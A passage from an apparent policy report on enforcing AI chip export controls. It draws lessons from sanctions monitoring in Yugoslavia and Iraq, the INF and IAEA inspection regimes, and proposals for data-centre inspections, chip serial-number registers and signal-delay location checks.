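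A good deal of fuel still reached Serbia and Montenegro. In 1994 and 1995, Albania imported much more fuel than it could use, and smugglers took the surplus to Montenegro, partly by boat across Lake Shkodër. Lorries also crossed from Macedonia, whose economy depended on the route through Serbia. SAMCOMM's method was not much help in these cases. The fuel really had been sold to Albania, so a call to the office that issued the papers would have confirmed that they were genuine. Comparing Albania's imports with its consumption would have revealed more.

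The Copenhagen conference called the sanctions "remarkably effective" and said they might have been the most important reason Belgrade accepted the Dayton peace agreement in November 1995. It gave most of the credit to cooperation between the missions and governments. But the conference participants had taken part in the sanctions effort themselves, and Belgrade had other reasons to negotiate, including military defeats of the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia that year. The network probably still made smuggling slower and more expensive, given the number of routes it covered.

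The network ended because the sanctions did. The Security Council suspended most of them the day after the parties initialled the Dayton agreement. SAMCOMM then planned to help Bosnia build a unified customs system, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Yugoslavia Meets with EU/OSCE Sanctions Coordinator* (1996). According to a summary by vLex, the European Commission proposed closing it at the end of 1996, when there were few violations left to investigate.

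### Iraq, 1996 to 2003: contractors at the gate

Iraq had been under sanctions since 1990. From December 1996, the UN allowed it to sell oil if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Iraq could spend most of the money on food, medicine and other approved goods. The UN hired companies to monitor both the oil exports and the imports. Saybolt, a Dutch firm, measured the oil at Ceyhan in Turkey and at Mina al-Bakr, an offshore terminal in the Gulf. Lloyd's Register, and later the Swiss company Cotecna, used several dozen inspectors to check incoming goods at a few border crossings and at the port of Umm Qasr.

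The UN gave suppliers of goods a reason to want inspections, because they were normally paid only after an inspector had confirmed that the shipment had arrived. Companies that export AI servers rarely want to be inspected.

But the inspectors were there to confirm deliveries under the programme, not to enforce the sanctions as a whole. They had no authority to examine lorries carrying goods that Iraq had bought outside the programme. They were also not responsible for checking whether prices were fair, and Iraq took advantage of this.

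The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) reports on an investigation led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the programme and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. It collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments, mostly by making suppliers pay for supposed transport or after-sales service. The committee linked such payments to the contracts of 2,253 suppliers, but stressed that an agent or another party might have paid without the company's knowledge. An inspector could not have detected these payments by checking the quantity of goods against the contract, because the two would have matched.

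Iraq made much more from oil it smuggled outside the programme, by pipeline to Syria and by road to Jordan and Turkey. Estimates of this income range from about $6 billion to more than $8 billion. Saybolt had no mandate to measure this oil, and the members of the Security Council knew about much of the trade.

The UN's choice of inspectors also raised doubts. Volcker's committee found that political reasons had overridden UN rules in the awards to Saybolt and Lloyd's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*. Saybolt told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that it had won its contract through competitive bidding. The inquiry's *Third Interim Report* covers a UN procurement officer, Alexander Yakovlev, and the solicitation of a bribe over the oil inspection contract.

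### The tanker *Essex*

On 16 May 2001 at Mina al-Bakr, the tanker *Essex* loaded the 1.8 million barrels of oil that the UN had approved, then more than 200,000 unapproved barrels. It did the same on 27 August. The two extra loads earned Iraq nearly €9.4 million.

At Ceyhan, flow meters recorded the oil independently of the inspectors. Mina al-Bakr had no meters, so Saybolt's staff measured the oil in the ship's tanks, and the UN had no other figure to compare with theirs. Iraq needed help only from Saybolt's team leader, Armando Carlos Oliveira, to hide the additional oil.

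The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that Iraq had bribed Oliveira. Its evidence included interviews with the oil minister and other Iraqi officials, as well as letters and records of payments totalling $105,819, a little over 1% of what Iraq earned from the oil. The minister said that Saybolt's managers had not known. Oliveira denied taking bribes and said he had not known about the additional oil at the time. In March 2002, days after leaving Iraq, he deposited $5,000 in cash at his bank in Lisbon. He said he routinely travelled with such sums, but a colleague told the committee that nobody needed that much cash on an oil platform. The committee also saw similarities between his handwriting and the figures on the loading forms, but did not consider them conclusive.

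The ship's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis, exposed the scheme in a letter to the UN overseers who reviewed Iraq's oil contracts. He wrote in September 2001 and enclosed two sets of bills of lading for each voyage, one for the approved oil and one for the rest. The letter arrived on 9 October.

The overseers shared the allegation with Saybolt the same day, and Saybolt investigated its own inspector. Its report, which took about a week, relied heavily on Oliveira's denials and cleared him. The UN office that ran the programme adopted this conclusion without investigating. It also spent two weeks giving Iraq a chance to reply before it told the Security Council's sanctions committee. Meanwhile the *Essex* had crossed the Atlantic, and the authorities in Curaçao stopped it from unloading there on 24 October.

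The trading company Trafigura had financed the purchases through a French firm, Ibex, which it later sued in London. The head of Ibex admitted channelling money to Iraq but denied knowing about one of the companies it had passed through. Four countries investigated, but none had charged anybody by October 2005. In 2006, Trafigura AG pleaded guilty in a US court in a case over the oil.

Somebody could have found the first load months earlier without an informant. Trafigura sold the whole May cargo to two American refiners, which received about a million barrels each, but the UN had approved only 1.8 million in total. A clerk who compared the approved amount with the refiners' receipts or US import records would have seen a difference of more than 10%, far too large to be a measuring error. This check would not have relied on anybody on the platform, and SAMCOMM had routinely made similar ones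 a few years before.

### Which differences mattered

| | Spain | Korea | Yugoslavia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | European ships and land frontiers; no aircraft, Spanish ships or non-European flags | Ten ports of entry | Land borders, the Danube and the Adriatic, with leaks through Albania and Macedonia | Only oil and goods within the programme |
| **Independence** | Board included governments that were sending arms | Half of each team from each camp | Officers from outside governments | Private firms under UN contract |
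| **Authority to open goods** | Observers watched unloading | Teams inspected what the host presented | Local customs officers opened goods, with foreign advice | Inspectors could examine programme goods |
| **Speed of cross-checking** | Slow, through the accused government | Little or none | Possible while the goods waited | No routine check at the oil's destination |
| **Consequence of a finding** | A request for an explanation | Often a tied vote | Local customs could hold or seize goods | Goods: supplier went unpaid. Oil: referral to governments |

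Authority to open goods explains less about how well observers did than one might expect. The foreign officers around Yugoslavia had no such authority of their own, while the inspectors in Iraq could unpack a programme shipment and still miss the kickback. Formal independence was not enough either. The Swiss and Swedish officers in Korea were independent of the northern authorities but could not reach the evidence.

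The most important difference was probably the attitude of the government that controlled the crossing. Yugoslavia's neighbours had asked for the observers, and their own officers could act on a warning within hours. In Korea, the hosts were the parties under inspection. In Iraq, the government at the loading terminal was paying people to keep quiet. Coverage mattered almost as much, since smugglers in all four cases used routes or flags that the rules did not cover. Being able to check a record with somebody in another country comes third, because it helps only once the goods pass an observer and somebody is willing to act.

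Four cases are too few to prove this ranking. The Yugoslav network also had more money, a fleet of warships and binding UN sanctions, any of which may partly explain its better record.

A centre like SAMCOMM would be cheap to set up for AI servers. SAMCOMM covered nearly all of a country's trade with 26 people, and there are far fewer large server orders to check. Persuading host countries to support a centre would be harder. Yugoslavia's neighbours lost trade by enforcing the sanctions, but several had a strong reason to cooperate because they hoped to join the European Union and NATO. So far, the main incentive the United States has given Malaysia and Thailand is the prospect of tighter controls if they don't cooperate.

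## Inspecting a data centre

A centre like SAMCOMM could confirm that a shipment's papers are genuine and that the servers landed in Malaysia. Someone then has to go into the data centre where the servers run. Suppose an operator in Johor has declared 1,000 H200 servers, with 8,000 accelerators in total. The table lists the steps of a thorough inspection in order. The costs are rough estimates and assume that an accelerator rents for about $3 an hour.

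| Step | What it can expose | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the declaration with building plans, power and cooling | A site too small for its servers, or suspiciously large | A few hours of paperwork |
| Count racks and servers | Missing machines | A morning of escorting visitors |
| Choose machines at random | Problems in places the operator would not have shown | Having to free any server on request |
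| Read serial numbers from the labels and the running chips | Swapped labels, replicas | About $24 per server per hour, more if a training job stops |
| Run a timed test | A weaker chip behind a convincing label | A few more minutes |
| Seal or film what must stay | Removals between visits | Slower repairs, cameras in the building |
| Return unannounced | Machines borrowed for the first visit | Staff on call to let inspectors in |

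### From the electricity meter to the chip

The servers in this example draw up to 10.2 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might add two or three more. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling plant must be able to remove about as much as the servers draw. Inspectors can get the site's power capacity from the utility and its cooling capacity from the firm that installed the chillers. A site with four megawatts of power capacity cannot be running everything it declared, and this check should have stopped the Keelung sale. A site with 40 megawatts also warrants questions, because the extra capacity may be for ordinary computers, next year's expansion or undeclared servers. Twelve months of meter readings will often show which explanation is plausible.

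Four of these servers in a rack draw about 41 kilowatts, so the inspectors would expect around 250 racks, which two people can count in a morning. A thermal camera would help them choose which machines to open, because a busy server blows out hot air and a replica does not. It would not prove that a cool machine is fake, because an idle server is also fairly cool.

The inspectors should draw their random numbers on the spot, using dice or their own device, and they need to draw in two directions. If they pick 15 serial numbers from the declaration and go looking for them, they test whether the declared servers are there. If they pick 15 positions in the hall and look those up in the declaration, they test whether the operator declared what is there. An inspector who works only from the list will not discover an undeclared machine. (The right number of machines depends on how small a diversion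 matters.)

A technician shuts down each chosen server, opens it and compares the labels on the modules with the list. Then the inspectors read the electronic numbers. The operator controls the software that normally reports them, so the server should start from a disk the inspectors brought.

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips allow a better check than a sticker does. Each chip holds a secret key from the factory, which it can use to sign a random number the inspector has just made up, and Nvidia's certificate confirms which chip signed it. The technician should unplug the network cables first, so that the signature has to come from the machine on the bench.

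Testing 30 servers for an hour each would cost the operator about $720 in rent. Interrupting a customer is more expensive, because a large training job usually stops when one server drops out. If all 1,000 servers have to repeat the last 15 minutes of work, the loss is about $6,000. That is very little for a site with more than $300 million of hardware, and an operator with a few spare servers can avoid most of the loss.

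### A test that the wrong chip would fail

A performance test is useful when the inspectors don't trust the markings. An H200 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and perhaps 1,400 trillion in practice. The weaker H20 can do at most 296 trillion. If the inspectors set a job of 84,000 trillion of these operations, a genuine H200 needs about a minute, while an H20 needs nearly five even at its theoretical peak, so a two-minute limit would distinguish them.

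The job consists of multiplying large matrices. The inspector supplies the numbers at the start, so nobody can have prepared the answers. Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *2n³* operations. Checking the result *C* is much easier, thanks to a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. The inspector's laptop picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

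*A(Br) = Cr*.

One check takes about *6n²* operations. For *n* = 50,000, the multiplication takes nearly 17,000 times as many. A wrong result passes a single check at most half the time, and it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million.

The test checks only that a chip meets a minimum speed, so it won't reveal a chip that is better than declared. It also doesn't distinguish an H200 from an H100, because the two do arithmetic equally fast. The inspector can tell them apart by filling the memory with random data and reading it back, since an H200 has 141 gigabytes and a standard H100 server module has 80.

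### Keeping the servers there

A numbered seal across the screws of a chassis shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, but technicians often have good reason to open it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, during which faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. At that rate, the Johor site would have about two faults a day. Not all of them would require opening a server, but if every chassis were sealed, inspectors would regularly find seals that had been broken for legitimate reasons.

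It would be more practical to film the exits and the repair bench, and to require the operator to keep every broken module until an inspector has read its serial number. Someone would then have to review the footage, or at least the parts where a door opens.

The return visit should be unannounced. If the operator has another site nearby, inspectors should visit both on the same day, because otherwise the operator could show them the same servers at each site.

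### Who can get in today

The United States has tried to secure the operator's consent in advance. In October 2024, BIS created a validated end-user programme for data centres, under which an approved site abroad could receive chips without a separate licence for each export. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes the terms. Four US departments would consider, among other things, whether an applicant agreed to on-site checks by American officials. The host government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure. Every six months, the operator had to tell BIS what equipment it held, when it had received each item, how it was using its computing power, who its customers were and what they did with that power. It could move equipment within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

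This arrangement suited an inspector, who would have arrived with a recent inventory and a customer list. It also gave the operator a reason to admit the inspector, because cooperation brought faster deliveries.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which favoured 18 allies and partners of the United States, then split the programme in two. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured partner could apply for one authorisation covering sites in most of the world, while companies from most other countries could apply for one country at a time. Holders of the broader authorisation had to give BIS 180 days' notice before equipment went to a new site. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 formally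 rescinded it. The rescission also ended the data centre programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight. It is not clear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under the programme.

Under the November rule, BIS instead expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, according to the National Law Review. An auditor could learn a lot from those records about who uses the chips, but the duty to keep them does not give the auditor a right to enter the data centre.

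BIS can still write inspections into individual licences. It will soon have an opportunity, because data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue doing so. An inspector would especially want to see customer files as well as racks at these sites. Exporters must also file a monthly report when they supply American-owned recipients in the five countries with new licence requirements. WilmerHale says the report must contain detailed product information, so an inspector could use it as a checklist if it includes serial numbers.

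Legal doubts may make operators less cooperative. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". An operator whose lawyers expect a dispute over past rentals will probably not volunteer its old customer files.

### The Gulf agreements

BIS could have put an inspection clause in export licences for the United Arab Emirates, but it has exempted some recipients there from needing a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that the July 2026 rule still requires a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* reports that the two Emirati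 companies' approval is due to expire on 6 April 2027. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply individually.

BIS says it will consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes the approval process as undefined. BIS could define it to include unannounced visits, and April would be a natural time to start.

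The public terms of the underlying agreements are vague. When the United States and the Emirates announced their AI partnership in May 2025, the Emirates promised to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The governments do not seem to have published those requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody may enter the data centres. The hardware would not be hard to count, since 35,000 chips fit into fewer than 500 racks of 72 chips each.

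### Thirty people at a missile plant

Governments have accepted far more intrusive arrangements for weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could keep building the longer-range SS-25 at its plant in Votkinsk, but one stage of that missile looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. Analysts could not reliably tell the two missiles apart in satellite photographs once they were inside canisters.

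The solution was to post inspectors at the exits. Up to 30 Americans could live at Votkinsk, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both groups could stay for up to 13 years. At Votkinsk, the Americans could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and open as many as eight missile canisters a year. They also had an X-ray machine that showed part of the missile through the canister wall. They had no general right to walk around inside the plant.

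The arrangement worked reasonably well, despite quarrels. In early 1990, a few missiles left Votkinsk without an X-ray because the two sides disagreed about how to operate the machine. American inspectors nevertheless stayed until 2009, though under a different treaty in the later years.

Checking AI hardware at the gate is attractive because inspectors can watch what leaves without learning what happens inside. The Votkinsk inspectors could ignore small vans because a missile would not fit in one, but an accelerator module fits in a rucksack. Inspectors at a data centre would have to search bags and repair crates every day, which staff would resent. They might settle for watching whole servers and relying on spot checks for the modules.

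Inspectors at a gate can also monitor only that site. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied the accusation. INF inspections had ended 13 years earlier, but even if they had continued, inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have seen the missile, because the firm that developed it was in Yekaterinburg.

### The nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras

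The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It cannot afford to keep people at all of them, so its few hundred inspectors make about 3,000 visits a year and rely on roughly 20,000 seals and more than a thousand cameras between visits.

An inspector closes a container with a seal that nobody can remove without leaving traces. One common type has a metal cap with a unique pattern of scratches on the inside. The agency photographs the pattern beforehand and compares it when the seal comes back to Vienna. The cameras sit in sealed housings and record at intervals. At the next visit, the inspector checks the seals, reviews the pictures and measures a sample of the material. If everything is intact, the inspector doesn't need to measure all the material again.

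How quickly the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. The target is one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI server needs no conversion and could be running for its new owner within days, so inspectors visiting every few months would mostly discover thefts after the servers were already in use. Cameras that transmit their pictures would help more than such visits.

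In June 2022, Iran had 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's surveillance cameras removed, including some at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. Inspectors could count the machines they were shown, but had no baseline for working out how many others existed. Centrifuges are a better analogy for AI servers than uranium is, because both are almost identical machines that a country can have in the thousands and that somebody can carry away.

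The agency's visits to enrichment plants also set a precedent for unannounced entry. Six countries with centrifuge technology, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed on the method with inspectors in the early 1980s. Inspectors can ask to enter the centrifuge hall four to twelve times a year in a typical commercial plant, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. They follow an agreed route and look mainly at the pipes and valves, because how the centrifuges are connected affects whether the plant can make weapons-grade uranium. They don't need to see inside the centrifuges, where the commercial and military secrets are.

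The INF Treaty, by comparison, gave the host nine hours to bring a short-notice inspection team to the site. That would be ample time to hide servers, though it was little time to hide a missile and its launcher.

### Inspectors in proposed AI agreements

Several researchers have proposed ways for countries to check each other's compliance with limits on AI development. All of the proposals require some access to data centres, but they rely on people to different degrees.

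Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme that relies mostly on the chips themselves. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers an AI system learns in training) held in its memory. The developer would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to prove which run had produced them. Other people would have to track who owns each chip, because the scheme fails if a country can collect enough untracked ones.

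*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods and how a country might evade each. Five, including satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Only the other two, chip location tracking and chip-based reporting, depend on special hardware. Most of the methods could start with existing equipment, although that is little evidence of how well they would work against a determined government.

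*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a government would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies, so for now verification would have to rely more on the layers that depend on people.

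The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, starts with several possible agreements, rather than with the device, and considers how countries could verify each one. This order is sensible because the agreement determines what evidence inspectors need. They can use the steps above to confirm that a data centre contains 8,000 accelerators, but verifying a promise not to train a certain kind of model requires evidence about the computation.

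The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the number in two servers. BIS's November rule, by contrast, starts at about 750 chips. The draft would concentrate chips in declared facilities, which would make inspectors' work there easier, but somebody would also have to search the rest of the world for undeclared clusters about the size of two servers. The treaty would also restrict some research. Counting chips does not reveal what researchers are working on, so the treaty would depend on interviews, informants and intelligence to find out.

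### What inspectors should not see

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a well-developed version for challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at a site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask the inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of entering them all. A host that limits access must make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. These rules have had little testing, because no country demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter century.

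At the Johor data centre, managed access could work as follows. The operator covers customers' names on the racks and switches off the screens. An inspector picks a server, and the operator moves the customer's job to a spare machine and erases the chosen server's memory. The inspector stays beside the chosen server to make sure nobody swaps the hardware. A local technician types the commands, using a disk that both sides have examined. The inspector leaves with eight serial numbers and a pass or fail on the timed test, and never sees a customer's data or a model.

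Erasing the server should satisfy most operators, but it also removes the evidence of what the server was doing. Logging off the computers is a harmless precaution at a chemical plant, but at a data centre it hides half of what an inspector might want to know.

### Can inspectors check the computation?

Counting chips does not stop anyone from using them in a forbidden way, which is a fair criticism of inspections. There are three main ways to address this, and each recovers part of the missing information about how the chips are used.

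Inspectors can look at the cables, much as the IAEA looks at pipes at nuclear sites. Training a very large model normally requires fast links between hundreds of servers, so a hall divided into small groups of servers with only slow links between them is poorly suited to it. But this evidence is getting weaker. Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (2023) trained language models across eight groups of chips with 500 times less communication than the usual method and no loss in performance. Those models were small by commercial standards, but further progress of this kind could undermine a treaty that relied on slow cables.

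Shavit's snapshots are more direct. To support a claim that a snapshot came from a permitted run, the developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of saved versions of the model. The inspectors pick two consecutive versions at random, load the first, repeat the training steps in between and see whether they arrive at the second. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of the original computing power. The match will not be exact, because large training runs involve small rounding differences, and how much difference to tolerate is an open technical problem. No government has such a system, which would also need a cluster that both countries trust, so that the inspectors can repeat the calculation without taking the model home.

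For export controls, a customer's identity often matters more than what the customer computes. An auditor can compare contracts, payments and account logs for a few randomly chosen hours of use. This requires no new technology and doesn't expose any models, but it does reveal the customer list, so a commercial auditor bound by confidentiality may be more acceptable than a government official. These records are also much easier to falsify than a chip's signature, and an auditor may not discover that the customer is working for somebody else.

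### Spies with inspection badges

The fear of espionage is reasonable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a matchbox. An inspector could also learn how a competitor arranges its servers or where its security is weak.

Inspections in Iraq in the 1990s also set a bad precedent. A UN commission inspected the country's weapons programmes and installed cameras at many sites. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence, without the commission's knowledge, had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the stations that relayed the pictures and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and the accusation turned out to be partly right.

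The usual precautions are to let the host reject individual inspectors, search them and examine their equipment. Inspectors can also bring two identical devices, so that the host can choose one for the inspection and take the other apart. This method would not have prevented the Iraqi case unless Iraq had been allowed to dismantle a relay station. The case also suggests that replacing inspectors with devices does not solve the problem, because a country that distrusts an inspector during an afternoon's visit is unlikely to trust a sealed monitoring box that the inspector leaves in the data centre for five years.

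The risk of exposing secrets during an inspection depends on whose data centre it is. A Malaysian company that rents out servers has customers to protect but usually no valuable model of its own, so a visit like the one described for Johor puts little at risk. BIS could ask for such visits now in exchange for a licence. An agreement between the United States and China would send foreign inspectors into the data centres of the leading AI companies, where they could expose the models. It would be better to begin there by counting the hardware and monitoring the gates, as at Votkinsk, and to add snapshots only after both countries have built the equipment and tested it by attacking it themselves.

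## Serial-number registers and location signals

The inspectors in the Johor example started from the operator's declaration of 1,000 servers. If the operator had bought 1,200 and sent 200 to China, the inspectors would have found every declared server in its rack and concluded that nothing was missing. To detect the other 200, they would need a purchase list from someone other than the operator.

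No government seems to keep a serial-number register of AI accelerators. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee in early December 2026 that smuggled Nvidia chips reach China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that about a month earlier, he had defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. At the hearing, he said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after somebody blocked some of its inspections, and that it had found no proof of smuggling but was still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Counting the chips in a company's data centres does little to show whether any were diverted unless somebody compares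 the count with everything the company bought, including through resellers.

### How a chip register would work

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a chip register. It argues that BIS cannot enforce its rules well because it has no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be. BIS would collect the register's data from exporters as a condition of a licence that it would normally grant, and owners would have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip.

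CNAS did not specify most of the bookkeeping, but the industry's existing records suggest how it could work. The manufacturer would make the first entry when it assembles a server, because it already knows which modules went into which chassis. The seller and the buyer would each report every later sale. If a distributor reports selling 64 servers and the buyer reports receiving none, a clerk can spot the discrepancy without a site visit. The owner would also have to report the address where the servers run and any change of address.

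CNAS estimates that about 5% of the A100 chips in a busy data centre fail each year. At that rate, 400 modules would fail at the Johor site each year, enough to fill 50 servers, and an operator who wanted to sell a few dozen working ones could report them as broken. The register should therefore keep a module's serial number until the manufacturer has the module back or an independent witness has seen it destroyed. A single report of a lost module might justify a telephone call, and several from the same site might justify a visit.

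Under the CNAS plan, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the register every two weeks. The owner of each selected chip would have to post it at short notice to the nearest of about 30 US commercial offices. In under ten minutes, an officer there would check the package receipt to see where the chip came from, look for tampering and read the chip's identity with a plug-in scanner. The office would send the chip back within a day or two. If a chip never arrived at the office, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

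BIS would check one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS calculates that this is enough to reveal smuggling of 10,000 chips or more, but not the theft of a few servers. For the million controlled chips that CNAS thought were abroad in 2023, this would mean about 500 checks a year at a total cost of roughly $11 million, mostly for staff. The Johor operator would have to send in about four modules a year, far fewer than the 400 that fail. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes a similar scheme with 5,000 inspections a year.

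The posting scheme is less practical now because most accelerators in large data centres sit on eight-chip boards or in liquid-cooled racks, which are harder to post than a plug-in card. CNAS also assumed that an owner could not bring a chip back from China in time, which is doubtful for something that fits in a rucksack, when a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. Site visits, which CNAS calls the gold standard, avoid both problems. CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, but importers in the Philippines split their shipments to use a similar exemption, and chip buyers could likewise split their orders into single servers.

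In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably reached a scale that significantly undermines the controls. BIS came closest to a register with the six-monthly inventories in its 2024 data-centre programme, which it has since abolished.

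### The weapons inventory in Ukraine

The United States has tried to keep a register of this kind in far harder conditions. When it gives another country certain sensitive weapons and equipment, such as Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, the Defense Department must track each item by serial number. In Ukraine, staff had 90 days after an item arrived to scan its bar code and enter it in a central database.

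On 2 June 2023, serial-number checks were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of equipment that needed them, or 59% by value, according to the US Department of Defense inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The inspector general also found that the database used to track the equipment was inaccurate.

The main causes were too few people and too little access. The US embassy in Kyiv was closed from February to May 2022, and inspectors set up a larger operation in a neighbouring country only in July. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) reports that one inspector there had to cover several logistics hubs. Small teams returned to Ukraine in November, but department policy kept them away from the front line, where many of the weapons went soon after arrival. Even with full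 access, inspectors could not have followed the usual procedure for so much equipment.

The 59% measures how much the register could not account for, not how much was stolen. When a check is overdue, the soldiers may have fired the weapon or had no time to scan it. Task & Purpose points out that the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

The department issued new guidance in December 2022, and some Ukrainian soldiers did the counting themselves. The backlog fell by 27% between February and June 2023, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024). DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (December 2024) found "significant improvements". This suggests that continued auditing can improve a register that starts badly.

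A register of AI servers should do better, because the servers stay in one building, outside a war zone. But Ukraine had good reason to help with the counting because it wanted more weapons, and a smuggler has no such reason. The department also fell behind on the first count, which required an inspector to meet the goods on arrival. For AI servers, it would be safer to make the first entry at the factory and have the technician who installs the machine confirm it. A ninety-day deadline would also be far too long for equipment that can leave the country in a day.

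### Locating a chip by signal delay

A register is only as current as the last report. Location verification is a technical test of roughly where a chip is, and a computer can repeat it every hour. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret factory key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time *t* that this took. If the signal travels at speed *v*, it has covered at most *vt* on the way there and back, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

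*d ≤ vt/2*.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Signals travel through air and space at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so an inspector who cannot rule out a radio or satellite link should allow for 1,500 kilometres.

Indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip takes to sign all make the circle larger than it needs to be. A signing time of 5 milliseconds adds 500 kilometres to the radius. A quick reply can therefore prove that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because the network may just be busy.

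A 10-millisecond answer rules out China only if the landmark is far enough away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the mainland is farther, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore this quickly is in neither place. The Chinese border is only a little over 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within about 5 milliseconds. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

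An ordinary computer in Johor could not pass the test for a chip in Shenzhen, because it lacks the chip's key. It would have to get the signature from Shenzhen, which would add a detectable delay. The test fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip, which is one reason to keep opening a few machines by hand.

Even a perfect result cannot confirm that a chip is at the address in its licence, because a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around Singapore contains dozens of data centres. It also does not identify who is using the chip, so chips rented out remotely would pass every time. A chip without power or an internet connection sends no response, wherever it is.

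### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

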